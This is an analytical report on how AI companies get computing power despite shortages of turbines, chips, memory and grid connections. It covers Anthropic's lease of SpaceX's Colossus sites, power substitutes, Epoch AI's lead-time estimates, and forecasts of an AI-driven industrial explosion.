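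In May, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at the newer Colossus 2, according to its stock market filing, as quoted by Willison (2026). That probably made it easier to rent Colossus 1 to a competitor. If SpaceX couldn't make good use of the older site, the deal increased the world's useful computing without adding any chips. But the deal depended on a rival having a large data center it didn't particularly want.

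Anthropic soon rented part of Colossus 2 as well. Under the June terms, it pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 chips across the two sites, or roughly $3,850 per chip each month (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). At that average rate, Colossus 1 alone would bring in about $850 million a month, enough to recover its estimated construction cost in 15 months, not counting electricity and other running costs.

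By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by sometime in 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Anthropic's short-term computing, which costs more than its long-term contracts, came to $5.0 billion in one quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on all its computing, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

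The main risk is that SpaceX may want its computers back. Either side can give 90 days' notice of termination from January 2027 on one agreement and from March 2027 on the other. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term, and SpaceX told regulators it could easily find other customers for the capacity. Anthropic could lose the SpaceX data centers by the end of May 2027, before it gets most of the capacity it has ordered elsewhere. It has a similar concern about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it and might put their own needs first.

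### Government priority

The US government can move an order up the queue without paying a premium. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, it can give an order a priority rating. The supplier then generally has to accept the order and delay unrated ones if necessary. Orders rated DX, the higher of the two levels, also take priority over those rated DO. A private company can't buy a rating. It needs a federal agency to decide that its project supports national defense, which the law defines broadly enough to include energy and critical infrastructure.

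Rated orders can severely disrupt supply for other customers. In December 2020, rated orders for Covid-19 vaccines forced the contract manufacturer Catalent to cancel production slots for Tepezza, Horizon Therapeutics' drug for an eye disease. The vaccine maker got its slots immediately, so patients had to wait for Tepezza. The drug had sales of $820 million in all of 2020 but only about $2 million in the first quarter of 2021.

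A government priority rating could probably move a data center's order ahead of other customers' orders at GE Vernova's factory in South Carolina. It wouldn't bind TSMC's fabs in Taiwan or ASML's factory in the Netherlands. If the government gave every large AI data center the same rating, they would still have to queue with one another.

Another part of the act lets the government pay for new factories. President Biden authorized this for transformers in June 2022, but Congress provided little money, and the average wait for a power transformer was still about two and a half years in mid-2025. Epoch AI thinks a government that spent enormous sums upfront could shorten waits further, but says there is little evidence about how much.

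### Why known customers come first

In April 2025 Duke Energy, a large American utility, agreed to take up to 11 of GE Vernova's 7HA turbines, in addition to eight it had recently secured. GE Vernova said the expansion of its South Carolina factory had made the deal possible. In February 2026 another utility, Xcel Energy, reserved five turbines as the first step in an alliance with GE Vernova that covers projects well into the 2030s. In their announcement, published by Barchart, the companies listed greater certainty of supply among the benefits.

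Customers like these offer manufacturers advantages that a large deposit can't fully replace. A utility that builds one plant after another can move a turbine to a different site if a project fails, and can tell the manufacturer what it will need in ten years. A newcomer might never finish its first plant, in which case the manufacturer keeps the deposit but loses decades of service revenue.

A newcomer can get around this by buying through a company that suppliers already know. Anthropic gets much of its computing power this way, and partners will find the land and electricity even for the data centers it describes as its own. But those partners then control part of what it needs.

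### How much time has money bought?

The best documented cases saved between several months and about four years.

| Case | Time taken | Usual alternative | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's first 100,000 chips | About 4 months | 1–2 years to build | 8–20 months |
| Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 | Under a month | 1–2 years to build | 1–2 years |
| Crusoe's rebuilt jet engines | A little over a year, as planned | 3–5 years for a large new turbine | About 2–4 years |

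This could save more time where grid connections are especially slow. Audun Martinsen, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, said a data center using converted jet engines could start running in about two years. The International Energy Agency estimates that connecting 100 megawatts to the grid in Northern Virginia can take around seven years.

All three cases in the table involved less than 1 GW. The buyers found an empty building, a data center that its owner could spare, and old aircraft engines. None of them got a chip factory, an EUV machine or a large new turbine years ahead of schedule. A buyer who wanted ten times as much would have trouble finding enough empty buildings, spare data centers and old engines.

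### When every buyer does the same

Suppose a factory makes 20 turbines a year, exactly what its customers need, and they all order three years ahead. The backlog is 60 turbines. One customer starts ordering five years ahead and always gets its turbines on time. The others notice and do the same, so the backlog grows to 100 and a newcomer has to wait five years instead of three. The factory's output and its customers' needs haven't changed. The customers have gained nothing and now have to guess their needs two years earlier.

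If every customer pays the same premium for earlier delivery, they stay in the same order and the maker keeps the extra money. Buying companies, sites and used turbines also gets more expensive as more buyers look for them. Leasing chips from a rival stops working once every rival needs its own.

Paying for expansion is different because each purchase guarantee makes it safer for a supplier to build. If all the customers in the example guaranteed enough purchases for the factory to double its output, everyone's wait would fall once the new production line was running. If the boom ended before then, they would be paying for turbines they didn't need. Unless its contract reserves the new output for itself, a single buyer also has a reason to let others pay, since it would benefit from the shorter queue either way.

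## Can buyers use other equipment instead?

A buyer facing a five-year wait for a large gas turbine can get electricity from other machines in roughly one to three years. Most of these machines burn more gas, but fuel costs little compared with what a data center earns. Substitutes for the newest AI chips help less, because nearly all of them need the same scarce memory and packaging.

### What can replace a large gas turbine?

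The first row of the table covers the most efficient kind of gas plant, in which the exhaust heat from a large gas turbine also drives a steam turbine. Efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity.

| Equipment | Delivery time | Cost per kilowatt | Efficiency | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine with steam turbine | 3–5 years, then 1.5–2 years on site | Up to $3,000 | Over 60% | The wait |
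| Aeroderivative turbine or converted jet engine | 1–3 years | $1,700–2,000 | About 40% | Burns half as much gas again |
| Piston engines | 1–3 years | $1,700–2,000 | 42–50% | Hundreds of machines to maintain |
| Fuel cells | From 2 months | $3,000–4,000 | 49–57% | Price, and new cells every 5–6 years |
| Boilers with steam turbines | 2–3 years, including construction | $2,000 | 35–40% | High gas use |
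| Ansaldo's mid-sized turbine | From about 1 year | Not published | 37% | Little recent record in new US plants |
| Solar with batteries | 1–2 years, including construction | About $10,000 | No fuel | Land and upfront cost |

Many of these figures come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), and prices have probably risen since. Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, reports that average gas turbine prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. Those prices must include much of the plant, since Wood Mackenzie projects $600 per kilowatt for the turbine alone. The efficiencies of aeroderivatives, engines and boilers are typical values, and the solar row is a rough estimate.

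If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, a 1 GW plant running all year burns about $200 million of gas at 60% efficiency and $300 million at 40%. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud company can earn $10–12 billion a year from each gigawatt, so the extra $100 million of fuel costs about 1% of revenue. S&P Global reported that Siemens Energy told investors speed was "currently more critical than efficiency".

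Spare machines cost more than the extra fuel, at least at first. Pandey and colleagues describe a site that needs 200 megawatts and has no grid connection. Seven 30-megawatt aeroderivative turbines carry the load, an eighth takes over if one fails, and a ninth fills in during maintenance. The nine machines total 270 megawatts, which raises the cost per usable kilowatt by 35%. Large turbines make the problem worse, because a site that runs on one 400-megawatt machine needs a spare of the same size.

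### Which machines avoid the blade shortage?

Switching to aeroderivative turbines doesn't avoid the backlog. They need the same kind of single-crystal blades as large turbines, and by December 2025 makers were scheduling many new orders for 2028 to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Turbine shortage threatens AI datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030*. Converted jet engines start with existing parts, but Data Center Frontier's *Aeroderivative Turbines Move to the Center of AI Data Center Power Strategy* (2026) warns that growing demand could cause shortages of replacement parts, technicians and overhaul capacity.

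GE Vernova sells aeroderivative turbines partly to give customers some electricity while they wait for a large turbine. The company says an aeroderivative can be ready to run in about six months, according to Power Magazine. Once the large turbine starts, the smaller ones can become the site's backup.

Piston engines work like car engines but are much bigger. They run at 600 to 700°C, so makers can build most of each one from ordinary iron, steel and aluminum. Many companies already make the smaller ones, because they closely resemble the diesel generators that data centers keep for emergencies. But a 2 GW site would need about 500 engines of 5 MW each, and its mechanics would have to service around 40 a week.

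A boiler plant burns gas to make steam, and its turbine stays much cooler than a gas turbine. The American boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox is building four 300-megawatt units to supply the data center company Applied Digital. The company first valued the project at more than $1.5 billion and planned to start operating it in 2028. By the time the customer gave the full go-ahead in March 2026, the price was $2.4 billion, according to Babcock & Wilcox (2026). The contract may have grown to cover more work, but the number and size of the units hadn't changed.

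This route still depends on a familiar supplier, Siemens Energy, which makes the steam turbines. Babcock & Wilcox has since ordered another 1 GW of these turbines for its next project, according to BIC Magazine's *B&W secures 1 GW of Siemens Energy turbines*. By September, the delivery date for new gas turbine orders was 2032, and more data center developers were turning to boilers (Robb (2026), *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*).

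Some buyers have gone to smaller turbine makers. In July 2026 Italy's Ansaldo Energia announced an order for eight 78-megawatt turbines for a data center project in Texas, with first deliveries in 2027. Ansaldo had not equipped a new American power plant for more than 30 years, according to Modern Power Systems. But over 70 turbines of this model are in service elsewhere, so lenders have a record to check. A gearbox between the turbine and its generator lets Ansaldo sell the same model for 50-cycle and 60-cycle grids.

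South Korea's Doosan Enerbility is a rare newcomer among makers of large turbines. It built Mitsubishi-designed turbines before developing its own, and it has an order for 1.9 GW to supply xAI. A new maker can therefore enter this market, but Doosan needed many years of preparation before the boom.

### Fuel cells and solar power

A fuel cell turns gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. California's Bloom Energy is the main supplier of fuel cells to data centers. Its chief executive, KR Sridhar, said it delivered power to an Oracle site in Utah in under two months, according to 董's *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元* (2026). At a New Jersey site, the planning board gave its approval three months after signing, and the first power was ready two months later.

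Bloom's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.24 billion, up 138% from a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bloom Energy (BE) Q3 2026* (2026). The company raised its full-year revenue forecast to $4.4–4.6 billion, from the $3.9–4.2 billion that Bloom Energy (2026) gave in July. At $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, that is only 1.1 to 1.5 GW of capacity. One very large data center could use all of Bloom's output for the year, so the two-month delivery time applies only to buyers who want a small part of it.

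Solar panels are easier to get than turbines, but they produce nothing at night, when a data center still needs power. In a sunny place, panels average about a quarter of their rated output. Supplying one kilowatt around the clock takes roughly five kilowatts of panels, allowing for losses and some cloudy days, and 16 kilowatt-hours of batteries. At about $1,200 per kilowatt for the panels and $225 per kilowatt-hour for the batteries, each kilowatt of steady supply costs $9,600. A 1 GW site would need more than 100 square kilometers of land.

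Combining solar with gas saves fuel, but buyers still have to wait for generators, because the site needs enough of them to run through long spells of bad weather. Baranko and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough* that an off-grid system with 44% solar power would produce electricity for $93 per megawatt-hour, compared with $86 for gas turbines alone.

### Connecting earlier by using less at peak hours

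A data center may not need its own power plant if it can cut its demand when the grid is busiest. Utilities build enough plants to meet the highest demand of the year, and much of that capacity is idle the rest of the time. The best study of this spare capacity is *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University.

Norris and colleagues took hourly demand in 22 American grid regions, which cover about 95% of the country's peak demand, and added constant new demand. They assumed the new users would cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the region's usual seasonal peak. The table shows how much new demand would fit.

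| Share of yearly electricity the new users give up | New demand that fits |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

At the lowest level, the cuts would last 1.7 hours on average and occur during about 85 hours of the year. Losing 0.25% of a year's electricity is equivalent to shutting down for less than one day, which is very little to give up for connecting even a month sooner.

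The 76 GW is about two and a half times the 30 GW of turbines that GE Vernova plans to build in 2030, but it is an upper estimate. The study leaves out bottlenecks on particular power lines, so a data center beside a full substation might still have to wait for a new one. It also assumes existing plants can run for more hours. The spare capacity is available only once, so electric cars and new factories would compete with data centers for it.

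Cutting a data center's power demand is technically possible. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours while keeping the work within agreed performance limits. Operators can slow training, move work to another site or switch to batteries. A trial this small doesn't prove that a 1 GW site could do the same, and regulators are still deciding what such a site should get in return for cutting its demand.

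### The wait moves to the substitute

A small share of the demand for large turbines is enough to fill the factories that make engines. Suppose turbine makers fall 40 GW a year short of demand. A smaller industry makes 5 GW of engines a year and has 5 GW on order, so its customers wait one year. If a tenth of the buyers who can't get turbines switch to engines, they order 4 GW a year on top of the usual 5 GW. After two years, the engine backlog is 13 GW and the wait is 2.6 years.

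Something similar happened at Wärtsilä, a Finnish ship-engine maker that also sells large engines to power plants. Its energy order book more than doubled between the start of 2025 and mid-2026, according to PortNews. Group sales stayed about flat, so the wait for its engines probably doubled too. Quartr's *Wärtsilä (WRT1V) Strategy update summary* gives lead times of up to three years for new contracts, which suggests a wait of about a year and a half at the end of 2024.

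| Date | Evidence | Wait for the first engines |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Estimate from the order book | About 18 months |
| December 2025 | Pandey and colleagues, piston engines in general | 15–24 months |
| April 2026 | Wärtsilä order for delivery in 2028 | 20–32 months |
| June 2026 | Wärtsilä order for delivery from 2029 | 30–42 months |

The April order was for 42 engines, totaling 790 megawatts, for a data center in Texas (Reed 2026, *Wartsila Gets New 790 MW Data Centre Power Order in Texas*). The June order was also for an American data center (Wärtsilä 2026). That customer may have wanted a later date for its own reasons, but Quartr also reports that Wärtsilä was largely sold out for 2028.

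Engine makers are expanding in response. Wärtsilä plans to raise output to about 2.2 times the 2025 level in early 2029. That would return the wait to roughly its late-2024 length if the order book stopped growing, which is unlikely while turbines remain scarce. Caterpillar is bringing back a 10-megawatt gas engine it stopped making in 2022 (Owens (2026), *Caterpillar sales surpass $20B as generators for data centers take off*). But its total backlog, which includes construction and mining machines, reached $78 billion in the third quarter, almost double that of a year earlier (Owens (2026), *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand*).

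### Older chips and other designs

An AI company that can't get enough of the newest accelerators could order older ones. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications to compare what it would take to match one B200, an accelerator from 2024. It measures performance in 16-bit calculations, a standard format for training.

| Accelerator | Number needed | Power | High-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|---|
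| A100 (2020) | 7.2 | 2.9 kW | 580 GB |
| H100 (2022) | 2.3 | 1.6 kW | 180 GB |
| B200 (2024) | 1 | 1 kW | About 190 GB |

TSMC could make A100s on its older 7 nm lines, which would free leading-edge wafers. But A100s need three times as much memory as B200s for the same computing, and they also need CoWoS packaging. H100s save almost no memory compared with B200s. Both older chips also use more electricity for the same computing, so a company short of chips and power would ease its chip shortage by worsening its power shortage. Existing older accelerators remain useful, but they are usually already in use.

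Cloud companies design their own accelerators, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Google's Ironwood TPU does about as many 8-bit calculations per second as Nvidia's B200. The main drawbacks are that the chip takes years to design and software has to be adapted to it. These chips let a buyer avoid Nvidia's prices and allocation, but like Nvidia's chips, they are made by TSMC and use high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. When Google gets more wafers for TPUs, fewer are left for Nvidia.

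Samsung and Intel offer a better chance of increasing the total, because they already own EUV machines and have had spare capacity. In July 2025, Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung for chips. A company that moves a finished design from TSMC has to redo much of the physical layout, which typically takes a year or more. It may also get fewer working chips per wafer because of lower yields. An accelerator made by Samsung or Intel usually still needs high-bandwidth memory. Intel's packaging can replace CoWoS, but it still needs a substrate containing scarce glass cloth.

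A few designs avoid both high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. The first chip from the startup Groq uses an older 14 nm process and keeps all its data in 230 megabytes of memory on the processor itself. It answers users' requests very quickly, but holding a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) takes about 300 of these chips, at one byte per parameter. The chip is also designed to run finished models, so it can't replace accelerators for training.

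### Spreading out training and using better algorithms

A company that can't get 1 gigawatt of power at one site could train a model across four sites of 250 megawatts each. It would need at least as many chips, but the power would be easier to find. The sites would have to exchange model updates, which can slow training. A full update for a model with a trillion parameters is two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and takes 16 seconds to send over a connection of one terabit per second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and training pauses for an exchange after every step, it takes 2.6 times as long. If the sites exchange updates every 500 steps, training takes only 0.3% longer.

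Less frequent exchange could make the model worse, because each site works for longer with outdated information. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023) found no such loss when eight groups of machines communicated 500 times less often than usual. But its models were thousands of times smaller than the largest in 2026. SpaceX's trouble combining its Memphis data centers also suggests the method is harder to use with mixed chips and an old network.

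Better algorithms reduce the need for all the scarce equipment at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a company could match today's results two years from now with an eighth of the computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the gains depend on training at large scale, so a company with few chips may benefit less.

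So far, AI companies have used these savings to train and run more capable models, and their demand for chips has kept growing. An improvement helps a company get more from the chips it has, but it gives a lasting lead only if rivals fail to copy it, and they tend to learn or rediscover new methods.

### When does a shortage become a matter of price?

Buyers can mostly get around the turbine shortage by paying more if they need power for a single data center of up to about 1 GW. Aeroderivative turbines cost $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, so 35% spare capacity for a 1 GW site costs $600–700 million. They are also less efficient, which adds $100 million a year in gas. If they let the site open two years earlier, it could earn $20–24 billion in that time. Even if most of that went on chips and other running costs, the aeroderivatives would probably pay for themselves.

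The same substitutes can't yet replace large turbines across the whole industry. Pandey and colleagues report that Bloom aimed for capacity of 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, and that Boom Supersonic, whose turbine is still new, aimed for 2 GW a year by the end of 2028. Caterpillar's turbine output averaged about 0.6 GW a year in the early 2020s, and 2.5 times that would be 1.5 GW. The three would total 5.5 GW a year, but yearly turbine orders exceed capacity by 40 to 50 GW, about eight times as much. Piston engines and boilers would add more. Flexible demand could add much more, but only where grid operators allow it and the local lines have room.

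Paying more for chips mostly changes who gets the limited memory and packaging. A buyer can accept slower chips, pay for a new design or spread training over several sites, but none of these will provide as much computing within a year or two as the accelerators it couldn't get.

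## How long does it take to turn a given sum into computing power?

In late 2026, a newcomer with $20 million can rent AI chips within days or weeks. One with $3 billion needs two to three years to get a data center running, and one with $300 billion would probably need at least five years to turn all of it into working computers. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated how this delay grows with the sum and predicted that it would slow the growth of AI companies' computing power. So far, that growth has been faster than Epoch AI expected.

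### Epoch AI's scale

Epoch AI's lead times run from the planning of a new AI model to its release, so they include more than the wait for equipment. The sums below are a company's total investment in computing. The $300 billion in the last row is therefore an order for chips so large that existing fabs might not be able to fill it, rather than the price of a fab. The last column is a rough estimate based on late-2026 waits for equipment, permits and grid connections.

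| Main step | Investment in computing | Epoch AI's lead time, 2025 | Newcomer, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none | Days to a few months |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years | 0.5–1 year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years | 2–3 years |
| Build a very large one with its own power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | 2–4 years with engines or small turbines, 4.5–7 with a large turbine |
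| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | About 2 years | 2–3 years, if the fab's owner agrees |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years | 5–7 years |

Epoch AI based each step on a few examples. Cloud companies let customers reserve hundreds of chips a few days ahead, so renting took almost no time. For buying chips, the example was Meta, which had waited six months for 10,000 Nvidia A100s. For a fab upgrade, Epoch AI added time for installation and testing to the 12 to 18 months ASML needed to deliver a machine. For a new fab, it started with about three years of construction and added time for permits.

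As spending rises from $30 million to $300 billion, or four tenfold increases, the lead time grows from almost nothing to between four and five years. Epoch AI's rule that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year comes from these figures.

The estimate for power plants is now the least accurate. Large American plants had taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI chose the low end because it thought demand from AI might overcome some of the usual obstacles. Instead, that demand added to the turbine makers' backlogs. The estimate for a new fab is also less relevant now because TSMC is already building many fabs, so a buyer with $300 billion can compete for their output without waiting for a fab of its own.

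### Renting chips in late 2026

Renting is still the fastest way to get computing power, but large amounts are no longer easy to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared the search for chips in early 2026 to booking seats on the last flight out. By October, small amounts were at least being advertised again. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported 36 offers of Nvidia's H100 from 34 providers.

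| Hourly rent per chip | August 2026, advertised | October or November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | $3.38 | $2.74 paid, $3.53 advertised |
| B200 (2024) | $6.22 | $9.52 |
| B300 (2025) | $7.98 | $10.85 |

The August prices are medians across 69 providers, quoted by Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for rented computing. The November prices for the B200 and B300 come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) and are based on a different method, so the jump since August may be exaggerated.

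The rental price of the H100 is the best sign of a shortage. Rent for a chip normally falls as better ones come out, and the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). But by 2026, customers were paying more than the 2024 price.

Demand seems to be growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that the world's capacity to run a given AI model grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the amount of text that models process grows about tenfold. The demand figure is uncertain because it mixes large models with small ones that need much less computing.

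### Buying chips and building a site

Chips take six weeks to six months to start running after Nvidia records the sale, according to Epoch AI's documentation. A newcomer will usually need longer than that to get a site ready.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion for 1.1 GW, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. The data center has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, so each H100-equivalent cost about $50,000. An H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of one H100, measured in 8-bit calculations per second (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*).

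Epoch AI also tracks construction with satellite images and permits. As of January 2026, the sites in its database took between just over one year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). By November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the largest sites were going from empty land to operation in under two years.

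A newcomer should expect to take longer than the times Epoch AI measures, which run from when crews visibly begin clearing land or building to the first sign that the site is running. By the time that work is visible, an experienced developer may have spent two years on zoning and a grid connection, and may have ordered its transformers.

Developers' announced opening dates are unreliable. The data company SynMax found that developers had claimed nearly 600 projects, totaling over 30 GW, would open in 2026. It now expects about 200 projects and 10 GW to open that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also found that companies' announcements did not match what was visible on the ground at two sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates.

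### Three newcomers in January 2027

Suppose three buyers start in January 2027 with $20 million, $3 billion and $300 billion. None owns a site or holds a delivery slot, and none adds money later. Their income covers electricity and staff.

The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which suggests about 40 million at the start of 2027. This report assumes that the total doubles each year through 2029 and then grows by half in each of the next two years. If it instead grew 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2031, it would reach almost 4 billion and need around 700 GW, even if every chip were as efficient as the newest.

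Prices matter as much as waiting times. Since 2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten. Each gigawatt therefore supports about 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier. If a gigawatt keeps costing $32 billion, the price of an H100-equivalent will fall from $50,000 in 2025 to about $25,000 in 2027, $12,000 in 2029 and $6,000 in 2031. Expensive memory could easily slow this decline.

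The table shows how many H100-equivalents each buyer has at the end of the year, with its share of the world total.

| | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 80 million | 320 million | 720 million |
| $20 million | 760 (0.001%) | None | None |
| $3 billion | 8,000 (0.01%) | 200,000 (0.06%) | 200,000 (0.03%) |
| $300 billion | 280,000 (0.35%) | 7 million (2%) | 35 million (5%) |

The smallest buyer rents H100s at $3 an hour each. It can rent 760 of them for one year, or about 150 for five years. The buyer gets the chips almost immediately but owns no hardware once the money is spent.

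The buyer with $3 billion spends $500 million on renting 8,000 H100s while it builds, and opens an 80-megawatt data center in mid-2029. It could get more computing sooner by only renting. At the rate Anthropic pays SpaceX, about $3,850 per chip each month, $3 billion would rent 65,000 chips for a year, but the buyer would own nothing afterwards. A buyer that needs a lot of computing for a single project might prefer that, if it could find an owner with that many spare chips.

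The buyer with $300 billion first leases a data center like Colossus 1, as Anthropic did, for about $50 billion over five years. In 2029 it opens 2.5 GW of its own data centers, powered by engines and small turbines, for $80 billion. It spends the remaining $170 billion on another 5.3 GW, which opens in 2031.

This case is optimistic. The buyer would need about 4% of the world's new AI chips in 2029 and 12% in 2031, even though it had no history with any supplier in 2027. If its first sites opened a year late, it would have less than 0.1% of the world's computing power at the end of 2029 instead of 2%.

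Without any delays, $300 billion would buy 12 million H100-equivalents at 2027 prices. The buyer would start with 23% of the world's computing power, compared with about 11% for OpenAI at the end of 2025. With delays, the buyer ends up with almost three times as many H100-equivalents because chips get cheaper, but a much smaller share of the world's computing power because everyone else has been buying too. Delays are therefore a much bigger problem for a buyer that wants to overtake its rivals than for one that only needs a fixed amount of computing power and can wait.

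### Has growth slowed as Epoch AI predicted?

Epoch AI's forecast accounted for both long lead times and investors' caution. Epoch AI argued that nobody would pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, since the returns are so uncertain. Investors would pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see whether the resulting AI earned money, and then decide whether to fund the next increase. If each round takes longer to build, investors also wait longer for evidence, and growth slows.

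In 2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of computing, growing about 2.2 times a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035. The later date implies average growth of a little over 1.5 times a year.

| OpenAI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power at year-end | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | – |
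| H100-equivalents at year-end | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1.7 million | – |
| Spending on computing during the year | – | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | About $50 billion |

OpenAI's spending grew 2.4 times in 2025 and roughly tripled in 2026, if it spent the $50 billion reported in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That would mean growth sped up. A forecast for 2035 can still come true, but growth would now have to fall well below 1.5 times a year.

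The world figures fit the forecast a little better. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly six times in 2023 (You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). But most of that slowdown came before the forecast, and 2023 was exceptional because ChatGPT had just set off a rush for H100s. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

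Investors have been much less cautious than Epoch AI expected. In June 2026, Epoch found that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed cash from their operations by the third quarter. Its August study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI companies' computing. These companies ordered the next round of data centers before the last one had paid off, so the pauses in the forecast mostly didn't happen. A buyer spending its own money could also avoid these pauses because it would have no investors to convince.

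Epoch AI warned that the effect might be only half as large as it estimated. It also noted that builders can shorten lead times, as xAI did in Memphis, and that developers can apply for permits before they have funding.

OpenAI also avoided much of the wait by renting from cloud companies that had started building earlier. AI developers can keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips as long as other users have computing to give up. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025. If their use quadrupled every year while the total grew 2.6 times, they would be using all of it by early 2029. After that, their use could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

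## Would highly capable AI shorten the waits?

Highly capable AI would probably speed up design, permit applications and factory start-ups, but its users would also order more equipment, so the queues for turbines and chips could grow before they shrank. Even in the most detailed case for very fast growth, energy output takes about four years to double after machines can do all human work. Researchers disagree mainly about how soon robots could build more robots, and whether a few hard-to-make parts, such as chips, would slow everything else down.

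In the fast outcome, called an industrial explosion, physical production grows very fast once machines can build more machines without human labor. Today a country that doubled its factories would not have enough workers to staff the new ones. If robots could do the work, factories could also build the robots needed to staff new factories.

### Could AI make human workers ten times as productive?

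AI could raise output by directing human workers, before capable robots exist. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI advises each of them and coordinates whole projects. They estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Average workers match the best ones | About 2 times |
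| Average firms match the best ones | About 3 times |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | About 2 times |
| All three | 12 times, rounded to about 10 |

The estimate assumes that more and better workers always have machines to work with. Suppose a blade foundry runs its furnaces 16 hours a day and scraps 30% of its castings. With extra workers it could run them for 24 hours, and with perfect direction it might scrap nothing. Its output would then be 2.1 times as high, and it would need more or faster furnaces to produce more than that.

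The threefold gain from better-run firms also looks high. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates a gain of roughly 15%. A manufacturing plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average plant. Binder attributes only a third of such differences to things AI could plausibly fix, such as management and training, and the rest to location, pricing and errors in the data. The two estimates may define productivity differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

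Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions. A tenfold gain is possible for work that depends mostly on people, such as wiring a data center, but much less likely for making turbine blades or chips.

### How soon could the number of robots double?

The most recent doubling in the world's robots took six years. Forethought estimates that once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, the next doublings could take about a year each. The calculation starts with how long factories need to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves:

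doubling time = value of buildings and machines ÷ value added per year

Value added is what a factory's output is worth beyond the materials and services it buys. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines, which gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. Forethought gives both figures in billions, which doesn't change the ratio, but trillions must be right because the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026) puts manufacturing value added that year at $2.28 trillion in 2017 prices.

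Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the result. The formula leaves out human labor, which is roughly half the cost of making physical capital, but robots would cost less and could work at night. Better direction by AI might also make factories two to four times as productive. Together, these adjustments bring the doubling time down to about a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar check this against the price of a humanoid robot. A robot that works day and night, twice as productively as an average worker, does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years because doubling the number of robots also requires new factories. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

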